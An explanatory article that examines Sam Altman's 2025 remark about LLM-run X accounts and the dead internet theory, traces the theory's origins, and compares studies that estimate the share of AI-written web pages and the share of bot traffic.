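# Sam Altman's worry about the dead internet theory

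## What did Sam Altman say about the dead internet theory?

The dead internet theory is the claim that most online activity and content come from machines, not people. It started on anonymous forums, where it also alleged a conspiracy, and for years few people outside them took it seriously. On 3 September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, brought it up on X, formerly Twitter. He wrote that he "never took the dead internet theory that seriously", but that it now seemed there were "really a lot of LLM-run twitter accounts".

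That was the whole post. An LLM, or large language model, is an AI system trained on text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. On an LLM-run account, a program uses such a model to generate posts and replies, then publishes them. Altman was writing only about accounts of that kind on one platform. He gave no figure and named no accounts, and "it seems like" reads as an impression from his own scrolling, not a finding from OpenAI's data. "A lot" also doesn't mean "most". If 1 per cent of the accounts on a network of 500 million were LLM-run, that would be five million accounts, which is a lot, but people would still run the other 99 per cent.

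### How the remark grew in the retelling

In *Sam Altman Says He's Suddenly Worried Dead Internet Theory Is Coming True*, Landymore (2025) wrote on 5 September that Altman was starting to worry, but Altman doesn't mention worry in the post Landymore quotes. Landymore's interpretation is plausible, because Altman used to dismiss this bleak idea and was now giving a reason to reconsider it, which probably didn't please him.

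Altman's post was still being quoted thirteen months later. LADbible's *People are concerned the 'dead internet theory' is finally coming true* (2026), an article of 5 October 2026 about AI-generated characters on Instagram, ended with it. The article correctly gave the year of the post as 2025 and included nothing newer from Altman, but a reader who missed the date could easily think he had just said it. Fortune's *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (2025) reported that Altman added to the remark on 8 September 2025 by discussing how real people now write.

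Reporters also overstated the scope of the remark. The summary of Landymore's article described Altman as open to the idea that AI models were polluting the internet as a whole. NDTV's *What Is Dead Internet Theory?* (2025) said he hinted that the theory "may not be a conspiracy anymore". A subheading in The Daily Dot's *Worldcoin founder says* read "Sam Altman pronounces the internet dead" (Worldcoin is a digital identity project that Altman co-founded). The Decoder's title, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discovers there really are a lot of LLM-run...*, was closest to his own words, though "discovers" presents his impression as a fact.

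Altman partly invited readers to treat X as a sample of the whole internet, because he named a theory about the whole internet and offered his observation as a reason to reconsider it. X may be a poor sample. Strangers there reply to strangers in public and a new account costs almost nothing, so activity on X is weak evidence about news sites, shops, personal pages or private group chats. By November 2026, the broader claim no longer depended on Altman. Paul (2026), in *What is the 'Dead Internet Theory' and should humanity be worried?*, started from the premise that AI-generated content is taking over the internet and asked whether people would still be able to connect with one another there.

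### Where the theory came from

Nobody has established who first proposed the dead internet theory. The first post may have appeared on Wizardchan, an anonymous image board, but the evidence is thin. The Spectator Australia (2025) says the idea circulated in darker parts of the web from the mid-2010s and reached the paranormal board of 4chan, a much larger anonymous site, in 2020. Such accounts are hard to check because 4chan deletes its old threads.

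The theory's name, and most of what people now quote, come from a single later thread. In January 2021, a user called IlluminatiPirate posted "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake" on a small forum, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, as Futurism's *Bots on Bots* recounts. IlluminatiPirate claimed to be building on earlier posts from the same forum and from Wizardchan.

Much of the thread describes a mood. In a passage that IFLScience's *Dead Internet Theory* reproduces, IlluminatiPirate wrote that the internet "feels empty and devoid of people", that it was sterile compared with 2007, and that though it looked gigantic it was "like a hot air balloon with nothing inside". A longer extract, in online notes titled *Dead internet theory*, includes the complaint that everything had collapsed into a handful of sites. If a few large platforms replace thousands of small forums and home pages,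 the web will feel emptier to someone who liked the forums, even if people, not bots, write every word on the platforms.

IlluminatiPirate alleged "a large-scale, deliberate effort to manipulate culture" and accused the US government of "artificial intelligence-powered gaslighting of the entire world population", an accusation that Know Your Meme's *What Is The 'Dead Internet Theory'?* highlights. Believers usually put the internet's death in 2016 or early 2017.

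The 2016 date is hard to defend given the technology of the time. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and ChatGPT in late 2022. Social media bots in 2016 mostly worked from scripts and templates. They could like, follow, repost and paste text, but they could not keep up a conversation. To fill the internet with convincing artificial people that year, someone would have needed secret technology well ahead of the published research.

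The theory spread anyway through YouTube channels such as All Time and The Why Files, and videos about it have over a million likes in total, according to Know Your Meme. The thread itself had more than 363,000 views by October 2025, according to *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’* (Rogelberg, 2025).

*The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021), an article in The Atlantic, brought the theory to a general readership. It also ran under the headline "Maybe You Missed It, but the Internet 'Died' Five Years Ago". The article began with a Twitter search for the phrase "i hate texting". One account had written "i hate texting i just want to hold ur hand" and received 16,000 likes. Another had written "i hate texting just come live with me" and received nearly 33,000. A third tweet, about kissing, had more than 48,000. The usernames and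 profile pictures also followed a pattern, and some Twitter users offered the accounts as evidence for the theory, which Tiffany considers wrong. The accounts are suggestive, but people who had noticed that a formula earns tens of thousands of likes would behave in much the same way. An outsider can't tell from three tweets whether the accounts are automated or run by people copying a formula.

By 2023, with ChatGPT out, commentators had become less sure. In The New Atlantis, Robert Mariani called the theory fun but "not true, at least not yet", and thought that widely available AI tools might make it true. He linked it to older scares about fake crowds, from the many false identities allegedly behind Gamergate, a 2014 online campaign over video games, to the Russian troll farms of 2016. The comparison is useful partly because it is inexact. Troll farms employ people to write dishonest posts,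 and a count of bots would miss them.

According to Know Your Meme, X users began to notice in late 2023 that inane replies from accounts with blue ticks, which X sells by subscription, were piling up under popular posts. Altman reported something similar nearly two years later, and many people who replied mocked him for being so late. Others thought he had a point. In a TIME article from the following week, which also circulates as Mykonos Ticker's *What to Know About the “Dead Internet” Theory*, the linguist Adam Aleksic said the former "lunatic fringe conspiracy theory" now looked a lot more real.

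### A plot, or only a majority

In its strong version the theory is about a plot: governments or companies have deliberately replaced human activity with bots in order to control people. In its weak version machines now account for most of what happens online, and nobody need have planned it. The Daily Dot draws much the same line, between full adherents and people who use the term casually. (Usage isn't settled. Some writers keep "strong" for a stranger story still, in which society has already collapsed and the bots are there to hide it.)

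The claim that bots make up most of the web and the claim that someone is coordinating them need different evidence. A spammer who wants advertising money, a search engine that indexes pages and an AI company that collects text to train a model can fill the web with bots without communicating with each other. So a high count of bots doesn't show that anyone is in charge of them. Someone who believes in a plot would need other evidence, such as orders, budgets or signs of a common operator.

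Writers still conflate the two versions of the theory. The Spectator Australia described it as a theory about a government psy-op, then declared that it "isn't wrong" because anyone who spends time online can feel the change, whether they blame "the Man" or capitalism. But if capitalism is to blame, the psy-op story is false. The Decoder also presented Altman's post alongside a definition in which the fakery is meant to manipulate public opinion. Altman had written nothing about manipulation, and his remark is relevant only to the weak version.

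The theory can also be read more as an old sceptical puzzle about other minds than as an empirical claim. Prospect called it a "joke-cum-conspiracy" in which you, the reader, are the last person on the internet and everyone else is a bot. The puzzle is harder to dismiss online, where we only ever see something on a screen, than in a deserted street, where somebody soon comes round the corner. No survey will answer it, but it may help to explain why a fairly small number of obvious bots can make a person suspicious of everyone.

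On 13 October 2025, about six weeks after Altman's post, Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian told the hosts of the TBPN podcast that "so much of the internet is now just dead". He blamed both bots and what he called "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop". Rogelberg noted that Altman had come to a similar conclusion, though Ohanian's complaint is much broader. It covers the whole internet, and the slop on LinkedIn often appears under the name of a real person, who may have used a model or written it themselves, so an audit of LLM-run accounts would miss it.

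Ohanian expected a new generation of "verifiably human" social media, and he thought live content and live viewers were already valuable as "proof of life". He said people now get their best information from group chats. He also invests in consumer start-ups, so he stands to gain if users come to want such products. That is a reason to look for better evidence than his impression, though it doesn't mean he is wrong.

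### Four claims inside the weak version

Even without the plot, the theory is too loose to test as it stands. In The Conversation's *The dead internet theory makes eerie claims about an AI-run web*, an article from 2024, two researchers defined it as the claim that AI agents predominantly create and automate the internet's activity and content, social media accounts included. Activity, content and accounts are different things, and a researcher who counts one of them learns little about the others. There are at least four claims in there that someone could check separately:

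1. Machines write most of the pages on the web.
2. Machines make most of the visits to websites.
3. Machines run most of the accounts on social media.
4. Most of what people actually see online comes from machines.

To find out who writes the pages, a researcher takes a sample and classifies each page as written by a person or a model. For large samples, the practical tool is an AI detector, software that estimates from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. The result depends on how often the detector errs. It also depends on what the researcher counts as AI-written, because a page that a person drafted and a model heavily rewrote doesn't clearly fit either category.

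Visits by bots are easier to count, since every request to a website reaches a server that can log it. A bot is a program that visits websites or runs an online account automatically. The term covers both a crawler that fetches pages for a search engine and a fake person arguing under a news story, which has caused a lot of confusion. Gizmodo's *Dead Internet Theory Lives: One Out of Three of You Is a Bot* based its headline on traffic figures from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. But the article explained that readers will never deal directly with most of these bots, which index sites, perform specific tasks or gather data to train AI models. A crawler can request a million pages overnight without posting anything for people to read. Rogelberg also treated traffic data as support for IlluminatiPirate's worldview, although IlluminatiPirate was complaining about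 fake people and fake content.

Altman's remark belongs with the claim about accounts, but bots' share of accounts can differ greatly from their share of posts. Suppose that bots run 5 per cent of a network's accounts and that each posts twenty times as often as a person does. Bots then write slightly more than half of the posts, and someone scrolling through replies would notice that share rather than the 5 per cent. The platform has the best evidence on who is behind an account, such as log-in records, devices and payment details, while outsiders mostly have to judge from behaviour.

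Some accounts are hard to classify even with full records. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing, posting or buying, often for a particular person. If a woman tells an agent to answer messages in her name, she owns the account but AI writes the messages, so it isn't obvious whether the account is LLM-run in Altman's sense. Another hard case is Jean Philanthrope, one of the Instagram characters that LADbible wrote about, an AI-generated man with a twirly moustache and a tweed suit who shadow-boxes in front of an AI-generated Eiffel Tower. A person may well choose and upload the videos, in which case the account is full of AI content without being LLM-run.

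What people see is probably closest to what believers in the theory are complaining about, and it can differ from everything else on the list. Suppose models wrote 90 of 100 articles and each was read ten times, while people wrote the other 10 and each was read 10,000 times. Models would have written 90 per cent of the articles but would account for only 900 of the 100,900 readings, which is less than 1 per cent. Someone counting pages would conclude that the internet was dead, even though readers rarely saw anything a model wrote.

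A few AI-generated accounts or posts can also reach many people. Jean Philanthrope is a single account on a platform with well over a billion users, so he makes no difference to any count of accounts, but he had around 238,000 followers in October 2026. Some of the "shrimp Jesus" pictures on Facebook, AI-generated images combining Christ with shrimp, had drawn more than 20,000 likes and comments when The Conversation described them in 2024. Search engines and social media feeds determine which few items reach millions of people, and only the companies that run them know in detail what they showed to whom. Likes are a poor measure of how many people saw something, because bots can click "like" as well. People who see AI-generated content aren't necessarily deceived by it either. Many of the people commenting under Jean Philanthrope's videos point out that he is AI-generated, some seem not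 to realise it, and others say they don't care.

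## How much of the web is written by AI?

AI writes a substantial share of the web, but probably less than half. The most thorough estimate is that about 24 per cent of web pages with a reasonable amount of text were AI-written in August 2026, meaning that a language model had generated or edited the text. Other recent estimates range from 9 to 50 per cent. They vary mostly because some researchers counted all existing pages while others counted only new ones, and some included any kind of page while others included only articles. Differences between detectors account for some of the remaining variation, and the rest is still unexplained.

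All of these figures are well below what some people expected. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report in which Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026.

### How detectors work, and how to correct for their mistakes

All of these estimates depend on AI detectors. Binoculars, a free detector, measures how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and tends to choose probable ones, so Binoculars first calculates how improbable the text is under one model. It then divides the result by a baseline, because some subjects are more predictable than others whoever writes about them. The baseline comes from comparing two models' predictions for the same text. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

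Text that models have memorised also gets a low ratio. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to look for websites that consist mostly of AI-generated text, and wrongly flagged htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible.

The company Pangram trains a language model on labelled examples of human and AI text, so its detectors can use any pattern that separates the two. Open Pangram, the free version, scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researcher decides how high a score must be for the text to count as AI-written.

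A stricter cutoff means fewer false alarms but more missed AI text. On one benchmark, according to He and Govindan, cutting Binoculars' false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent of human texts raised the share of AI texts it missed from 20 to 27 per cent. Short texts are also harder to classify. In another test, Binoculars missed 4 per cent of AI texts that were 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and 20 per cent of those that were 128 tokens long.

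Two error rates are enough to correct a count. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. In a large sample,

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

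Suppose a detector flags 10 per cent of all pages, catching 60 per cent of AI-written pages and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human-written ones. The true share of AI-written pages would then be about 15 per cent. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 153 would be AI-written. The detector would flag about 92 of those and about 8 of the other 847, which makes about 100 flags, or 10 per cent.

The estimate depends heavily on the detector's error rates. If sensitivity were 90 per cent, the same 10 per cent flag rate would imply a true share of about 10 per cent. If sensitivity were 60 per cent and the false positive rate were 5 per cent, the true share would be about 9 per cent. Researchers therefore need to know the error rates for the kind of text in their sample, and web pages are messier than the essays and news stories in most benchmarks.

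### The 24 per cent estimate

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured false positives on the web itself. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 scans of the web made between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a public archive. Hardly any web text from before 2022 came from a language model, so nearly every flag Open Pangram raised on those older pages is a mistake. They had set its cutoff so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of the older web pages in English only, and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language.

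Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the older pages. It flagged two, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged, so it gave no evidence that Open Pangram's flags were real AI text from early models.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large labelled collection of AI-written web pages, and results vary between benchmarks. Open Pangram detected 72 per cent of the fully AI-generated English texts in one benchmark, and 94 per cent of the texts written jointly by people and a model in another. Outside English it detected only 36 per cent, in a test that used text from models of around 2023.

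Visokay and colleagues fed all this into a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the true share together. The estimated AI-written share for August 2026 was 23.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, then by 8.1 points a year up to August 2026.

That interval greatly understates the real uncertainty. The estimate stays between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent under most changes to the model, but those versions all assume that the detectors' accuracy changed just once, after 2021. When Visokay and colleagues let the accuracy keep drifting in a pilot on a small part of the data, they couldn't distinguish a rise in AI text from a rise in false positives. Their estimate for the end of the period ranged from 9 to 22 per cent, depending on how much drift they allowed.

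The single shift seems a more reasonable assumption than a steady worsening of the false positive rate. The rate could worsen steadily if people were starting to write more like chatbots, but the change would have to be large to account for most of the measured increase in AI writing.

Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on every page containing English as an independent check, but on real web pages it did about as well as chance. Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The headline figure therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

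### Why another count of the same archive found 10 per cent

In August 2026 Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) put the share at 10 per cent in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a data essay from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. They too used Open Pangram on a sample from Common Crawl, which consisted of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026.

The disagreement is bigger than it looks, because Visokay and colleagues covered every language. Their estimate for English pages alone is 32.8 per cent, and that is the fair figure to compare with the 10 per cent estimate.

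Much of the gap comes from which pages were counted. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words, which removed login screens, menus and very short pages. Only 58 per cent of the pages in the archive met that minimum. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* mentions no minimum length in its methodology. If the detector flagged none of the shorter pages, 32.8 per cent of the longer pages would be about 19 per cent of all pages. Counting the bilingual pages as English, which a looser language filter might do, would lower that to about 16 per cent.

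Correcting for detector error explains less of the difference. Pew Research Center reported the share of pages flagged, without adjustment. The false positive rate in its study was around 1 per cent, judging by pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram on English benchmarks outside its training data, and the lowest sensitivity they found was 66 per cent. Using those two rates, the formula raises Pew's 10 per cent to about 14 per cent, still less than half of 33 per cent.

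Visokay and colleagues tried to reconcile the figures themselves. They calculated that the detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 per cent of all English-language pages without text extraction. They wrote that this range "brackets" the 10 per cent, but 10 is below the range, so a gap of roughly 3 to 9 percentage points remains.

The most likely explanation is that the studies used different cutoffs. Pew Research Center counted pages that scored 0.2 or more, a cutoff chosen to match the results of a commercial Pangram model. It flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. The other study's cutoff flagged 4.5 per cent of English-language pages from before ChatGPT. That average is inflated because the sample deliberately included many pages from the best-known sites, where false positives were most common, but even on the most obscure sites the rate was 2.5 to 2.7 per cent. A cutoff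 that flags more human pages will probably also flag more AI pages, particularly lightly edited ones.

Pew Research Center also gave the detector all the text in the body of a page, including any menus and footers, which can dilute an AI-written article's score. Visokay and colleagues removed most of that surrounding text first. Timing hardly matters, because the samples are a month apart, and even at the recent growth rate for English pages, the AI share would rise by less than one percentage point in that time. Running both procedures on the same few thousand pages would show how much each difference contributes.

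An estimate of 10 to 15 per cent is reasonable for the share of everything a crawler collects, including nearly blank pages such as login screens. But the dead internet theory is about who is doing the writing, so the estimate for pages with some text is more relevant.

### New pages and old pages

The web contains decades of material that no chatbot could have written. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of all the pages they studied, but in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

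Both figures can be true of the same web. Out of 1,000 pages, 300 might be recent and 700 old. If AI wrote 35 per cent of the recent pages and none of the old ones, it wrote 105 pages, or 10.5 per cent of the total. A person who mostly reads new material would see AI text about three times as often as someone picking pages at random.

The recent share is much less certain than the total, though. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the pages that Pew Research Center sampled had a publication date in their code, so the figure of 35 per cent for July 2026 comes from at most about 1,500 pages. Dated pages are also unrepresentative, because blog posts and news stories are more likely to carry a date than a plumber's home page, and nobody knows how often AI wrote the undated ones.

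Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, avoided that problem by using the Internet Archive, which records when it first saved a page. They sampled pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025, took the longest paragraph from each, and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English. By mid-2025 the detector Pangram v3 classed about 35 per cent of new websites as either AI-generated or AI-assisted. (They call them websites, but the detector saw one paragraph from one page.)

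Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram v3 after testing four detectors, and it made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. The test was small, with 20 human and 20 AI texts in each length range. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in 20 would still make no errors on 20 human texts about a third of the time. The share of text flagged as AI was about zero before ChatGPT came out, which is more reassuring because it checks the detector on real web pages. They also tested whether AI writing had effects such as a narrower range of ideas and more factual errors, with mixed results.

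Pew Research Center compares its 35 per cent with this figure and treats the two as broadly consistent. But one describes pages that were new in mid-2025, while the other averages over everything published between the end of 2022 and July 2026, including the early months when few people used chatbots. If the share among new pages kept rising after mid-2025, the match could be a coincidence.

The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that advises companies on getting traffic from search engines and chatbots. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that primarily AI-generated articles made up 36 per cent of new English articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 48 per cent after two years, and close to 50 per cent in every quarter from early 2025 to early 2026. The firm took 55,400 dated articles from Common Crawl, ran them through the AI detectors Pangram,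 GPTZero and Copyleaks, and averaged the results.

Graphite has a commercial interest in what companies believe about AI articles, but it published its method and error rates, which many marketing studies do not. Its main finding has also changed. Its first study, in October 2025, used 65,000 web addresses and a single detector, and concluded that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. The new series uses three detectors, which lowered the estimates by 3.3 points on average, and AI articles are ahead in only one quarter, the last of 2025, with 50.9 per cent. Axios emphasised the half that people still write in two headlines, including *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

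Correcting for Graphite's own error rates barely changes the estimate. The three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT, and missed about 1 per cent of AI articles on average. However, the AI articles in that test came straight from three recent models, without human editing. If human editing makes AI articles on the web harder to detect, and the detectors catch only 80 per cent of them, the true share is about 62 per cent rather than 50.

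Axios cautions that many articles now mix human and AI writing. But Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9 per cent of Graphite's articles, and GPTZero labelled only 6.4 per cent as mixed. Either mixed writing is rarer than people think, or detectors mostly classify it as purely human or purely AI.

| Study | What it counted | Latest data | AI share | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages with some text, all languages | August 2026 | 24% | Open Pangram, Binoculars |
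| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages | July 2026 | 10% | Open Pangram |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | Open Pangram |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | May 2025 | 35% | Pangram v3 |
| Graphite | New English articles | March 2026 | 50% | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks |
| He and Govindan | English sites that are mostly AI-generated | July 2026 | 21% | Binoculars |

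Pangram appears in every row but the last. The company also gave Dolezal and colleagues a grant to use its software, and Visokay and colleagues credits. Both teams write that it had no say in the research, and there is no sign that it did. But a weakness common to Pangram's models would affect nearly all of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used a different tool. In Graphite's data, however, the two rival detectors showed a similar trend.

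### Has the growth stopped or sped up?

Graphite found that AI writing among new articles plateaued from early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that its growth across all existing pages nearly doubled from the same point. These findings can both be true. If half of new pages are AI-written, the AI share of all pages will keep rising towards a half as new pages are added.

It should not speed up much, however. The AI share of all pages grows each year by roughly

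(share of pages that are new or replaced) × (AI share among new pages − AI share among existing pages).

Rough numbers for English pages show why Graphite's estimates are hard to reconcile with those of Visokay and colleagues. Between February 2023 and January 2025, the AI share of new articles averaged perhaps 35 per cent in Graphite's data, and the AI share of existing pages averaged about 9 per cent, a difference of 26 points. After January 2025 the averages were 50 and 24 per cent, so the difference was the same. If new and replaced pages made up a constant share of the archive, the AI share of existing pages should have kept growing at about the same rate. Visokay and colleagues instead estimate that its growth rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year for English-only pages. If the AI share of new articles stayed flat at 50 per cent, the yearly turnover of pages would have had to rise from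 about a quarter to about two-fifths to produce that increase.

Turnover may have risen, since AI makes it easier to publish more. People may also be using AI more on pages that Graphite leaves out. Its sample contains only dated articles and listicles, but the web is also full of product descriptions, service pages and company home pages, and businesses may have started using AI for those later than for blog posts. Owners can also rewrite old pages with a chatbot, which increases the number of AI-written pages without adding new articles.

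Alternatively, one of the trends may be partly an artefact. Graphite's plateau could hide growth if writers have learned to edit AI drafts until detectors miss them. The acceleration could be exaggerated if Open Pangram's false positives have been rising. The uncorrected figures from Bestvater and colleagues also show an acceleration, with the flagged share of .com pages rising from 5.5 per cent in early 2025 to 6.6 per cent later that year and 9.4 per cent in 2026. The statistical model therefore probably didn't create the acceleration, but a problem with the detector still could have, because the corrected and uncorrected figures both rely on it.

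Dolezal and colleagues classed 35 per cent of new English pages as AI-written or AI-assisted in mid-2025. A year later, Visokay and colleagues found almost the same share, 33 per cent, among all existing English pages with some text, including old ones. The overall share could be this close to the share among new pages only if almost everything in the archive is recent, the share among new pages has since climbed well above 35 per cent, many owners have rewritten old pages, or the two studies classify AI writing differently. Probably more than one of these is true, but no study separates their effects.

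### Where AI text is concentrated

AI-written text is more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues divided domains into six groups by PageRank, which scores a site highly when many other high-scoring sites link to it. The most central group has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and 11.6 per cent of its pages contained AI-written text in August 2026. The share was 27.5 per cent in the least central group, which holds nine in ten domains. Typical less connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant.

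The two least central groups accounted for 79 per cent of the growth in AI text since December 2021, but they also contain 70 per cent of the pages. AI text has grown at every level, and even the central group's 11.6 per cent is far above its share before 2022.

The divide is sharper between domain endings. AI-written text appeared on 29.5 per cent of .com pages, 14.6 per cent of .org pages and about 6 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. Bestvater and colleagues found the same order in 2026, with 9.4 per cent for .com, 4.6 for .org and around 1 for .edu and .gov. The ranking is probably right, since both studies found it even though their percentages differ by a factor of three or more.

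The comparison between languages is less certain. Visokay and colleagues estimated 17 per cent for pages with no English, about half the English figure. But Open Pangram misses most AI text outside English, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which they had no test data. Reasonable changes to their assumptions gave estimates from 13 to 18 per cent. The English figure was higher in every version, so that finding is fairly safe, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

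American newspapers show the opposite pattern. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 8 per cent of the English articles and 31 per cent of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. To check whether machine translation explained the difference, they translated 300 articles and tested them again. Translation tended to lower the AI scores, so it is an unlikely explanation. Small bilingual newsrooms in the US may rely on AI more than publishers in Spanish-speaking countries do.

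Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of the newspaper articles as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture, or 9.1 per cent in total. (Pangram employees helped write the paper.) An outside test had put the detector's false positive rate at 0.08 per cent, so false positives can't explain the result. The total is well below Graphite's 50 per cent, which suggests that newspapers, even struggling ones, still differ greatly from the articles that companies publish to attract search traffic.

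Within the press, Russell and colleagues found large differences:

- Papers with a circulation above 100,000 had AI use in 1.7 per cent of articles, against 9.3 per cent at smaller papers.
- Weather stories scored highest of all topics, at 27.7 per cent, while stories about war and conflict were at 4.3 per cent.
- Two owners, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15 per cent. Hearst's was below 1 per cent.
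- At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of opinion pieces but only 0.7 per cent of news articles.

Outside contributors wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces, so a newspaper's rules for its own reporters don't necessarily keep AI text out of the paper. Readers would rarely know, because only seven of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand disclosed any use of AI.

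AI text also clusters by site. A detector may misjudge one page, but if the same person or model wrote the whole site, the detector will be right more often than wrong over many pages. He and Govindan therefore took 15 pages of solid prose from each site and looked at the spread of Binoculars scores. On test sites of known origin, this method wrongly flagged 0.12 per cent of human sites and missed about 2 per cent of AI ones. The low false positive rate is important when AI sites are rare. If 5 per cent of sites were AI-generated, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would make about one flag in six wrong.

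By this method, 2.0 per cent of Common Crawl's sites were mostly AI-generated in late 2022, and 20.9 per cent in the first seven months of 2026. The definition is stricter than in most other studies, since it excludes sites where a person wrote the text and a model polished it. But only about 9 per cent of the sampled sites had 15 suitable pages, so the result applies to English-language sites with a lot of text, not to the typical small business site with five pages.

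He and Govindan call their figure a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. It is surprising that Binoculars worked for them, since Visokay and colleagues found it nearly useless on web pages. Combining 15 pages, filtering them carefully and learning the cutoff from web data must help, but it is unclear whether these steps fully explain the difference.

### Pages are not readers

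In these counts, a page that nobody opens has the same weight as one with a million readers. Common Crawl doesn't record who reads each page, so researchers have to study readership indirectly.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Its detector classified 14 per cent of the articles there as AI-generated, and 7 per cent of those in first place. Among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, the share was 18 per cent. The detector had a false positive rate of 4.2 per cent and missed 0.6 per cent of AI articles. Correcting for these errors lowers Google's 14 per cent to about 10, and the 7 per cent for first place to about 3. In Graphite's other study, roughly half of new articles at the time were AI-generated. Search results include older articles, which explains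 some of the difference, but AI-generated articles also ranked below human-written ones for the same search terms.

Bing seems less selective, or how-to questions may attract more AI content. In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to titles, and 13.6 per cent of the sites they could classify in the results were mostly AI-generated. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one of these sites in the top 20. Someone searching for how-to advice therefore has a good chance of seeing an AI-generated site in the results, but a smaller chance of clicking on it.

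PageRank gives another rough guide by using links to approximate how much time a person would spend on each site if they clicked at random. The most central group in the data from Visokay and colleagues has 4 per cent of the pages but would get 30 per cent of this person's time. Weighting their six groups by time instead of by pages lowers the AI-written share from 24 per cent to between 16 and 21 per cent. Real people, however, go back to the same few sites and follow whatever their feeds recommend instead of clicking at random.

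None of these estimates cover social media feeds. Common Crawl can't collect content inside apps or behind logins, and it doesn't include many large social media platforms even where their posts are public. Detectors are also unreliable on very short texts, so Visokay and colleagues excluded standalone posts and comments, and they say nothing can be concluded from their estimates about AI text on social platforms. Altman was talking about accounts on X, where a typical post is far too short to meet their 500-character minimum.

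## How much online activity comes from bots?

Bots make about a third to three-fifths of requests to websites, depending on which requests a company counts. Most of these bots index pages, copy text or try stolen passwords, but Altman was writing about accounts on X, for which there is much less evidence. Older estimates of the share of Twitter accounts that were bots or fakes range from under 5 to 15 per cent, and none of them separately counts accounts that post text written by a language model.

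### The latest traffic figures

Imperva, a security company owned by the French group Thales, publishes one of the best-known counts of bot traffic every year. According to its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), bots made up 53 per cent of web traffic in 2025, up from 51 per cent in 2024.

On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted figures that put bots at 57.4 per cent of requests, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*. But TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, puts bots at 34.8 per cent for June. The share was 35.5 per cent from July to September 2026, up from 30.1 per cent a year earlier.

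The lower total is the right one to compare with the "nearly one-third" that Gizmodo reported in 2025. On a consistent measure, bots' share rose by about five percentage points in a year. Comparing Gizmodo's figure with the one in Prince's post could suggest that the share had almost doubled in nine months.

### Why one company has two totals

Prince's figure covers only requests for HTML, the file that contains a web page's text and structure, according to the label on Cloudflare's chart, quoted by the marketing trade site Affiverse. The lower total covers requests for every kind of file.

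Bots' share of web requests depends on whether the count covers all requests or only those for HTML, because a person's browser requests much more than the HTML. Suppose someone opens a news article, and the browser requests the page and then 30 pictures, fonts and scripts. Two crawlers visit the same page and request only its HTML. The bots have made two of the three requests for HTML, or 67 per cent, but only two of the 33 requests in total, or 6 per cent.

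If Cloudflare's two totals for June 2026 are both right, the difference is smaller than that, and people generate about 2.5 times as many requests per page as bots do. Many bots evidently load pictures and scripts too, or request data that isn't on a web page.

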